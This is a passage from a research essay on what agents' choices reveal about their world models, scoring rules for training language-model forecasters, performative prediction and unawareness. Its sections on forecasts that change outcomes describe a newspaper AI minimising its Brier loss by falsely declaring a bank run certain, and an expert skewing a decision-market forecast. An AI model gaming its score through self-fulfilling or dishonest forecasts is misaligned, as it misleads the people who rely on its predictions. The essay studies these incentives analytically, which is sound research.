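Now suppose the reward changes to include the second coordinate, rising until that coordinate reaches 13, with large penalties beyond that. The model predicts that eight moves along the second axis will reach 12, which is safe, but the third move actually reaches 15. The agent's scores under the old reward didn't reveal this error because it had never affected them.

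Training the model for accuracy alone would not have solved the problem. With equal numbers of moves along each axis, the most accurate single step length is the average, 3.25. A planner using that figure would expect three moves along the second axis to reach 9.75, and would also go over the edge. It would do worse under the original reward too, because it would predict that even one move along the first axis goes too far. A model with only one step length cannot be right about both axes, and the training objective determines which errors it makes. A model with a separate number for each axis could learn both step lengths, provided that the agent had tried both moves and that its training rewarded accuracy on both.

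Researchers still train models this way where the reward is unlikely to change. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that do machine-learning work, training a model to predict an action's score before the agent carries it out. An agent with many different goals can ignore less of the world. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes that different world models can produce the same values and best policies, but proves that only one world model is compatible with the values for a rich enough set of goals.

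### What an agent with many goals must know

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem is much weaker than the claim often attributed to it, that any good controller of a system must contain a model of that system. A controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something closer to the popular claim. People now use "world model" for everything from video generators to robot controllers (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) with a known limit on its error.

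Their agents pursue goals instead of maximising a reward. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also combine sub-goals, either as a sequence to achieve in order or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

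The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to some depth n, it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible agent's chance of success,

where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

Theorem 1 concerns environments with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Under these conditions, anyone who can see what the agent would do for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with

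|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

An agent that always performs as well as possible can thus be off by at most 0.10 for goals of depth 51 and 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a fairly accurate model if it does so on deep enough goals.

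The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent plans with it or represents it in a form a person could easily find.

### Reading probabilities from choices

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose that when the bass stock is at a medium level and boats land 2,000 tonnes, the stock grows the following year with probability 0.5. We ask the agent to bring the stock to the medium level and land 2,000 tonnes, 25 times. It can take as long as it likes to return to the medium level between attempts. With its first action, the agent must commit to one of two goals, either that the stock grows after at most k of the 25 attempts or that it grows after more than k.

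The agent should bet on "more than k" when k is 5 and on "at most k" when k is 20. We raise k one step at a time and note where the agent switches. At k = 11, "more than k" has a 66% chance, so a perfect agent chooses it. At k = 12 the two goals are equally likely, and at k = 13 "at most k" has a 66% chance. The agent therefore switches at 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

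An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the less likely goal if that goal is at least half as likely as the other. The agent may therefore switch anywhere from 11 to 14, which gives estimates between 0.44 and 0.56. These are well inside the theorem's limits of 0.10 and 0.14, which come from a general inequality that isn't exact for this case.

Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, first returning to the state and then getting the specified result. The opening action adds one more, so a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51, and one with 2,500 attempts has depth 5,001.

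The bets reveal little about rare events. If a transition has a probability below about 2.7%, it probably won't happen in 25 attempts, so the agent should always bet on "at most k". An agent that thinks the transition is impossible would make the same bets. Richens and colleagues accept that, at any finite depth, an agent may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. For a fishery, a 1% yearly chance of collapse could be one of them.

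### Depth is not distance in time

A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals it contains and doesn't measure time, although Richens and colleagues describe deep goals as long-horizon tasks. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the agent could take two years or two thousand years to bring the bass back to the medium level. There is also no discount factor. A depth of 51 therefore doesn't give the agent's planning horizon in the sense used in the previous section.

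The theorem limits errors in one-step probabilities, but it doesn't give the predictable horizon, which is how far ahead those probabilities support a useful forecast. That horizon depends on how much chance is involved and how fast the remaining errors grow. For example, someone who knows that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 has a perfect model of the coin, but can't predict the next toss any better than by using the long-run average.

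If an agent has only immediate goals, its choices need not reveal how likely any transition is. In Theorem 2, every goal concerns the state immediately after the agent's first action. To choose perfectly, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probability. An agent that plans with γ = 0 has a similarly easy task, but with rewards instead of goals.

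### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. For comparison, the average probability across five possible outcomes is 0.2. Raising the maximum depth to 600 only reduced the errors to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned.

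Every agent failed some goals completely, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them, yet the procedure still worked. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average across the bets. Part of that version's error bound depends only on the failure rate, so deeper goals can't fully make up for failures.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its agents were built with a world model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its data and used them to plan. The experiment showed that a model can be inferred from an agent's choices alone. But it could not show that an agent built without a model develops one, which is the theorem's more surprising implication.

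Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. This shows that the network represented the current state, but not that it had learned the transition probabilities in Theorem 1.

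### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 doesn't cover agents that choose at random or agents that can't see the full state. Cifuentes (2026) extends it to both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomness makes the agent's choices less informative. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, but we can learn nothing from its choices. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. For an agent with no failures, 25 attempts and a probability of 0.5, the error limit rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Each of these goals offers a choice between only two sequences of sub-goals.

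The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. The bets have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as necessary. The only decision that matters is the opening bet, and to bet well the agent must still know the transition probability.

The result also depends on defining goals in terms of the true states, including those the agent can't see. An agent can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

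Nayebi studies goals in which the agent bets on what it will observe. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so success doesn't identify the hidden transition probabilities. But success does require some memory, because if two histories look the same now but make different futures likely, an agent that bets well on those futures must distinguish between them. A manager betting on next year's bass survey would have to remember whether the stock had been shrinking, but wouldn't need to know that herring were the cause.

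The two results are compatible because what a manager must know to do well depends on who sets the goals. If someone who knows about herring sets goals that involve them, a manager who does well must know how herring behave. But when nobody has thought of herring, no goal will involve them, so good performance is no evidence that the manager's model includes them. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

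### Changed environments and causes

Richens and Everitt keep the goal the same and change the environment, the reverse of the setup so far. They prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its results if it does well across a large enough set of these changes. The closer its results are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be.

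A small example shows why correlations aren't enough. Suppose herring and bass are each scarce in half of all years, and in 80% of years they are either both scarce or both plentiful. A forecaster should warn boat owners that bass will be scarce if the probability is above 60%. Then a disease wipes out most of the herring. If scarce herring cause scarce bass, the probability is 80% and the forecaster should issue the warning. If scarce bass cause scarce herring, the probability is still 50% and the forecaster shouldn't. Both accounts fit the old records equally well, so a forecaster who reliably decides correctly after such changes must know which one is right.

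The proof again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. The method is to mix different changes to the environment in varying proportions and find the mixtures at which the best decision switches. With enough of these switching points, one can calculate the causal links, even between variables the agent never observes.

Adapting to a new environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue every goal perfectly in its usual environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, because either causal direction can produce the same transition probabilities.

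The causal theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as issuing a forecast, but not setting a quota, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. The agent is told what has changed, which makes its task easier and the theorem stronger. But the theorem assumes a fixed list of variables, so it doesn't cover the appearance of a new one. It also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable on the list, and an agent that does well only across a smaller set of changes may know less.

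### Are capable agents confined to learnable domains?

Richens and colleagues infer a limit on AI from Theorem 1. If an agent needs an accurate model to keep its failure rate low across many goals, a low rate can be guaranteed only in "solvable" domains, where the agent can feasibly learn the dynamics and use them to plan far ahead. In other domains, they argue, agents will have to learn partly while acting, at a pace limited by their environment.

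The first step is sound. Suppose the available records can't distinguish a growth probability of 0.3 from one of 0.7. If the agent is offered the bet with 25 attempts and k = 12, it has to choose without knowing which probability is true. The right choice succeeds 98% of the time and the wrong one 2%, so either choice would almost always fail under one of the two probabilities. Tossing a coin would reduce the worst-case failure rate to about a half, and no strategy can improve on that without more information.

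However, a domain can be learnable but still unpredictable. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible agent, which faces the same chance events. If storms at spawning time make most plans for the fishery fail, they make the best agent's plans fail too. An agent that knows how often storms come can meet the theorem's standard while rarely achieving its goals. So an agent that has learned the dynamics may still be unable to plan far ahead.

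The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean the agent will fail. The theorem's standard covers goals that test every transition, most of which nobody has. Boettiger's rule of nudging the harvest up or down with the stock does fairly well without identifying the growth curve, though it would do very badly at the bets. The bets also force the agent to commit with its first action. A manager who could watch the fishery for ten years before committing might learn enough to choose well, which is the learning on the job that Richens and colleagues have in mind.

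The inference is therefore best read as a limit on what anyone can guarantee about an agent across all goals in an unfamiliar domain. It is weaker evidence of how well the agent will do at any particular goal.

Structural uncertainty also undermines the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a finite set of states, listed in advance. If the list leaves out herring, a medium stock has no single probability of growing. The theorem also assumes that the environment is *stationary*, meaning that its transition probabilities never change. If a new predator arrives, the agent's choices may still reflect the old probabilities. Richens and colleagues think their limits are probably even tighter in more realistic environments, but their proof doesn't show this. Once an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that a successful agent has an accurate model.

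The third assumption is that every state can be reached from every other. The bets rely on this because the agent has to return to the same state repeatedly. An extinct fish stock can't return to the medium level for another attempt, so the theorem doesn't apply to a fishery that can collapse permanently, even though the manager most needs to know the probability of collapse.

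## How can distant forecasts be rewarded?

An agent rewarded for its catch may never learn how likely the fish stock is to collapse. The ministry could instead pay somebody to forecast the collapse, with a bonus for accuracy. That works well for next year's stock. For the stock in thirty years, the bonus arrives too late to motivate much work, and by then the forecast may have changed what happened.

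### Scores that make honesty pay

Under the Brier score, a forecaster's loss on a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). If the forecaster's real belief is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other part is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected loss. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%.

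Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the ministry set the penalty equal to the distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is smallest at p = 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also highest at p = q. The two rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of 0, the forecaster loses 1 under the Brier score and an infinite amount under the logarithmic score.

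Both results assume that the forecaster can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and that most work on scoring rules relies on it.

### Language models trained on resolved questions

Since 2025, several groups have used the Brier score to train language models as forecasters. The model reads a question and some news from before the event, reasons, and reports a probability. It usually does this several times per question, and the training algorithm reinforces the reasoning behind the attempts that scored best. As in testing, the events must be more recent than the text the model originally learned from.

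In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They showed it each question only once, because after that it would already have learned the answer. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes training a larger model on questions about whether something would happen by a given date. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches for its own evidence and had it forecast each event on several dates.

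| Work | Training questions | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 written by software | 1,265 later ones from Polymarket | Brier 0.215, calibration error 0.089 | Brier 0.190, calibration error 0.062 |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000, from August 2024 to December 2025 | A Metaculus contest in spring 2025 | Score 38.6 | Score 45.8 |
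| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events, from August 2025 to February 2026 | 230 events, from March to May 2026 | 41.6% correct, Brier 0.731 | 50.5% correct, Brier 0.626 |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be compared with each other. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often those events happen. Mantic's score is a rescaled logarithmic score, with 0 for answering 50% to everything and 100 for perfect foresight. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all the possible answers to a question, which gives larger numbers than the yes-or-no version.

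Two of these gains should be discounted somewhat. The 0.190 in the first row combines seven forecasts per question, and the best model trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151. Some of Mantic's training questions are more recent than the test contest, so the news supplied with them could have revealed how some test questions turned out.

Ye and colleagues also checked where their gain came from. When other models read the articles the trained model had found, their Brier scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

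A proper score can still produce dishonest forecasts if the training algorithm alters it. GRPO, a popular algorithm, takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average for the same question, and divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model's attempts are split between 5% and 15%. If the event doesn't happen, their losses are 0.0025 and 0.0225, a difference of 0.02. If it does happen, the losses are 0.9025 and 0.7225, a difference of 0.18. The event happening should therefore count nine times as much as it not happening, but dividing by the spread makes them count equally. By a formula that Ye and colleagues derive, this moves the model's target from 10% to about 1%, and lower still once its forecasts start to fall.

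Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, 39% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, 8% were that extreme, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-answer.

The Brier score can also discourage guesses on open-ended questions, such as who will be a country's next prime minister. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 such questions, which software had written from news reports. When rewarded with the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned almost nothing. Adding a full point for a correct answer cut this to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it gives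 the model no reason to exaggerate its confidence.

### Do the gains reach further ahead?

All this training covers fairly short ranges. Chandak and colleagues, for example, supplied news up to a month before each event.

Some short-range results are encouraging. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event, rather than one, improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those within three days. The extra dates also gave the model almost four times as many training cases, which may explain part of the gain. On Chandak and colleagues' test questions, which ran from May to August 2025, scores worsened each month, but the trained model still outperformed the original.

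There is little evidence about longer ranges. Chandak and colleagues checked forecasts of events up to 2028 for consistency, for example whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. In their detailed results, training reduced inconsistency by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, though their main text gives larger figures. Training also made the probabilities of an event and its opposite less consistent.

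Nobody has yet shown that practice at forecasting next month's news improves forecasts for the next decade, and *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The paper studies models that predict a changing system step by step from their own output, as AI weather models do. It proves that training on short horizons leads to worse long-term predictions, while training on long horizons also works well for short ones but is harder to do. The result may not apply to a language model that answers a ten-year question in one go, because it doesn't compound errors from step to step.

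### The wait for an answer

Training directly on distant questions would mean waiting for the answers, and the delay makes effort less worthwhile. To a forecaster with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a £1,000 bonus thirty years away is worth 0.9³⁰ × £1,000, or about £42, so it isn't worth spending £100 on research that would secure it. The delay doesn't give the forecaster a reason to lie, because discounting shrinks every possible score by the same factor.

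The larger problem for a learning algorithm is that few outcomes arrive, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If an event's true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in squared error, and chance variation on any one question is much larger than that. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

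Short-term questions supply many answers quickly. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on live questions and updates it daily, and the model's accuracy generally improved over eight days. If each update had to wait for the answers to thirty-year questions, eight updates would take 240 years.

Replaying past events gives a model only limited practice at distant forecasts. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 resolved events with dated news, so a model can practise without anyone waiting for the outcomes. But if the model's original training text runs to mid-2025, then by mid-2026 it can practise only on forecasts of up to a year ahead.

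### Substitutes for the outcome

One way to avoid waiting for the outcome is to score a forecast against a later one. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that the bass will collapse by 2056, and expects next year's evidence to move a well-informed forecast to either 20% or 40%, with equal probability. If the bonus shrinks with the squared distance between the report and next year's forecast, the forecaster does best by reporting the average of the two, which is the 30% they believe. The Bellman update similarly corrects the estimated value of one state using the estimated value of the next.

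The scheme fails if the same person makes both forecasts, because repeating any number every year earns a perfect score. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market designed to avoid this. People report in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and the market has a fixed probability of closing after each report. The market pays people for moving the forecast closer to the final one. The last few people get a flat fee instead, since they could otherwise gain by misleading the final forecaster.

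Srinivasan and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying in this market if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that people start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and have separate pieces of evidence. But shared prior beliefs can be wrong. If every participant's model leaves out herring, so will the final forecast, and the market's payments won't reflect the omission.

Training can also reward forecasts for matching market prices instead of outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) does this with prices from heavily traded prediction markets, and reports that the model learns better this way than from outcomes, which depend a lot on chance. A price of 70% gives the model more information than a single yes or no, but the model also learns the market's mistakes.

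*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that may never have a checkable answer. Forecasters with good records are divided into two teams, and each forecaster is paid for predicting the other team's median forecast. The idea is that forecasters can best predict what careful people will conclude by working on the question carefully themselves.

But paying forecasters to agree doesn't guarantee careful work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize if their numbers match. They might all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick web search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If the others know that one of the three always does the modelling, and expect to reach the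 same answer by doing it too, then only the 500 million answer remains stable.

To test the method, researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases on 30 June. One group could win a prize for accuracy, a second group could win a prize for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score them. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

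*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that these participants were predicting a panel they had reason to trust, rather than each other. Skilled forecasters who had to predict each other might be better at colluding. The questions also resolved within four weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about distant forecasts.

Errors that all forecasters share are harder to deal with. A tournament on existential risk used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's forecasts, as a stand-in for accuracy on questions that won't resolve for decades. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and those who did it worst put it at 7%. The lower figure may not be more reliable, because superforecasters in the same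 tournament underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they gave chances of only 9%, 7% and 20% to results that AI systems went on to achieve on three benchmarks, while experts in the field gave 21%, 25% and 44%. Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who had expected those results would have scored best by hiding that view and predicting the low chances that others gave.

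### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a well-known analyst publishes the probability that a fishery will close within ten years. A high figure makes banks less willing to lend to boat owners, which makes closure more likely. If the analyst reports p, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.7p.

A report of 0.667 is the only one that remains true once it's public, because publishing it makes the probability of closure 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.667 = 0.667. Its expected Brier loss is 0.667 × 0.333 = 0.222. If the analyst instead reports that closure is certain, closure becomes 90% likely and the expected loss is 0.10. The Brier score therefore rewards a false report that also makes closure more likely.

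The earlier proof fails here because the forecaster has some control over q(1 − q). Exaggerating adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the analyst's loss, but it also makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the q(1 − q) term from 0.222 to 0.09.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalised this problem in 2020 as *performative prediction*. A prediction is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the world that results from it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other prediction would score better when each is scored on the world that results from it. In the fishery example, the stable prediction is 0.667 and the optimal one is 1.

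In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that every strictly proper score has cases like this. Under fairly mild conditions, a report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both honest and optimal. For yes-or-no events, they can design a score that keeps the dishonesty as small as one likes, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then become so uneven that a human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an error below a certain size, which depends on the forecaster's influence.

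They also give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be self-consistent. Under their formula for how readers react, the AI gets the lowest Brier loss by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95% likely.

Training can avoid this incentive by treating the observed outcomes as fixed. Suppose the analyst covers many similar fisheries and reports a 100% chance of closure for each. When 90% of them close, the analyst revises the forecast to 90%. Then 83% close, and after the next revision 78% do, with the forecasts approaching 66.7%. The analyst never looks for a report that would make the outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this kind of retraining settles on a stable prediction under suitable conditions.

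The resulting forecast is honest but not necessarily desirable. In the bank example, forecasts that start at 50% settle at 10%, and forecasts that start at 70% settle at 90%. The two final forecasts have the same expected Brier loss, although one of them probably causes a bank run.

Most of the language models described above learned from questions that had already resolved, so their training forecasts couldn't affect the outcomes. Forecasts can affect outcomes if a model trains on live questions and people act on what it predicts. This influence is harder to rule out for distant events because people have more time to react.

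### When only one option is tried

A planner needs a forecast for each option but sees the result of only one. Suppose the ministry asks an expert how likely the bass are to recover under a large quota cut and under a small one. It adopts the policy with the higher probability and later scores the forecast for that policy. The expert believes the large cut has a 50% chance of working and the small cut 10%. If the expert reports both honestly, the ministry makes the large cut, and the expert's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the expert instead reports 5% for the large cut and an honest 10% for the small one, the ministry makes the small cut, and the expected loss is 0.09. The false forecast is never checked because the ministry doesn't make the large cut.

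A *decision market* is a prediction market used in this way, with separate forecasts for each option. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied the obvious rule of always taking the option with the best forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) states that under such a decision rule, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy in every case.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed choosing at random, with at least a small chance for every option, and dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. If the ministry has a 1% chance of adopting the small cut, the loss on the forecast for that cut is multiplied by 100 when it does, so on average the forecast has full weight. The expert's expected total loss is then the same as if the ministry had tried both policies, which is 0.34 with honest answers and 0.54 with the lie about the large cut.

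The ministry must then sometimes choose a policy that it expects to be worse. It can do this rarely, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities make the experts' rewards erratic and the worst-case losses large. Randomising is hardest to justify for irreversible choices. For example, a ministry can't reasonably let boats fish out the stock one time in a hundred just to give its experts a reason to forecast honestly.

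*Proxy Forecasting* suggests scoring experts on observable proxies for the consequences of each option, so the decision maker can take the best option instead of randomising. Reciprocal scoring also avoids randomising. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters to predict each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 hypothetical policies. They told the forecasters to assume immediate adoption, so that a policy wouldn't look harmful merely because governments tend to adopt it when deaths are high. But nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies the government didn't adopt, so the method can't reveal a mistake that both teams made.

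The ministry could also pay the expert a share of the recovered fishery's value instead of scoring forecasts. The expert would then have a reason to recommend the better policy, but no particular reason to give accurate probabilities, and might have to wait decades for the money.

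## How can an agent reason about variables it does not know of?

Every scoring method in the previous section works only if someone first asks the right question. If neither the forecaster nor the ministry has ever thought of herring, no bonus will make the forecaster warn the ministry about herring.

### Updating when the truth is not on the list

As the bass-only models showed, Bayesian updating only moves probability among the models already on the agent's list. A model with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data, and a model nobody has thought of has no probability to update.

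Suppose the bass decline in half of all years, purely by chance. The manager has two models, one with a 30% chance of decline each year and the other with a 60% chance. Both are wrong, but the second is closer. Over a century with 50 declines, the odds shift toward the second model by a factor of about 800, so a manager who gave them equal weight at first ends up 99.9% sure of a false model.

If the two models are equally wrong, the agent's beliefs may never settle. When one model gives a 40% chance of decline each year and the other gives 60%, each decline multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and each good year divides them by 1.5. A century with 55 declines and 45 good years is not unusual, and it gives odds of nearly 60 to 1 in favour of the 60% model, which a later run of good years can reverse.

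*Embedded Agency*, a long essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a guarantee about forecasts that holds even if every model is false. If an agent starts with weight w on some model, its total logarithmic score never falls more than ln(1/w) behind that model's. With two equally weighted models, the limit is 0.69 however many years pass, so the manager forecasts almost as well as the better of the two false models. The guarantee doesn't extend to decisions, and in Boettiger's second simulation the model that forecast better led the manager to overfish.

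Whether an agent notices its mistake depends partly on what its actions reveal. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) contrast two stories in *Unintended Consequences*. In one, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start breeding cobras to collect it, many escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor had never thought of snake breeding, but the result contradicts the governor's original beliefs and shows that the policy was a mistake. In the other story, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe the sun won't rise without it. The sun rises every day, so they never learn that it would rise without the ritual.

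The tribe is in what Halpern and colleagues call a *steady state*, in which an agent takes the action it believes is best and sees only evidence that its beliefs can explain. They show that an agent's causal beliefs may stay wrong even after infinitely many interactions. A manager who closes the fishery every spring and credits the closure for a healthy stock could be in the same position.

To represent the governor's change of mind, they give the agent fallback beliefs to adopt if it sees evidence that its current beliefs rule out. The agent needn't be conscious of these in advance. This describes how someone might abandon a model, but the replacement still comes from a finite set that the theorist specified beforehand.

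### A prior that leaves nothing out

One approach is to include every possible world among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every world that a computer program can simulate. It weights these worlds by the *Solomonoff prior*, which is like writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler worlds, which need shorter programs, start with more weight. Some of the programs simulate a sea with herring in it, though none of them contains the word "herring", and a run of odd bass surveys would raise their weight.

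The guarantee on forecasts now holds against every computable forecaster. If a 1,000-bit program forecasts the fishery well, AIXI's total score can never fall more than 1,000 bits behind the program's, where one bit is the penalty for guessing a coin toss. That gap becomes negligible when averaged over enough forecasts, but this could take centuries for a manager who gets one survey a year.

Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. *Embedded Agency* treats another problem as more fundamental. AIXI is outside the world and larger than it, whereas a real agent is a small part of the world it models. The manager's decisions affect the bass, so a complete model of the fishery would have to include a complete model of the manager. One reader objected that a fractal contains perfect copies of itself, but another replied that this takes infinite detail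 and real computers have finite memory.

A real agent's prior will therefore usually leave out the true world. The assumption that the prior includes it is called *realizability*, and the known proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to forecasting well, all rely on this assumption. When agents model each other, the assumption can be inconsistent. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each predict the other's move and play to beat it, both predictions can't be correct. Researchers have found a prior that avoids this contradiction by letting forecasts be random, but it requires agents with unlimited computing power.

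Some models apply the same idea on a smaller scale by leaving room for an unlimited number of hidden states. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, object that such states have no names or meanings, so an agent can't explain its decisions in terms of them or ask an expert about them.

An easier alternative is to add "something else" to the list and give it a probability of, say, 10%. But updating after a sharp drop in the stock requires knowing how likely the drop would be if "something else" were true, and a hypothesis with no content doesn't determine that. The economist George Shackle saw a related difficulty in the 1950s, which Svetlova and van Elst (2012) recount in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* When someone adds a sixth hypothesis to a list of five, the probabilities of the original five have to fall,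 even if no evidence has turned up against them. Shackle proposed rating how surprising each outcome would be instead. Several outcomes can be completely unsurprising at once, so adding a new one needn't change the others' ratings, as Svetlova and van Elst (2014) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*.

### Can standard models represent unawareness?

Economists and logicians have also asked whether their models can describe an unaware agent, even from the outside. A standard model consists of *states*, each a full description of how things might be. An *event* is the set of states in which some statement is true. Typically, an agent knows the statement if it is true in every state the agent can't rule out.

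In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini published a theorem that many people took to show that standard models can't represent unawareness. It rests on three principles, which Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, set out:

- An agent that is unaware of something doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it doesn't know it.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular thing.
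- An agent that is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

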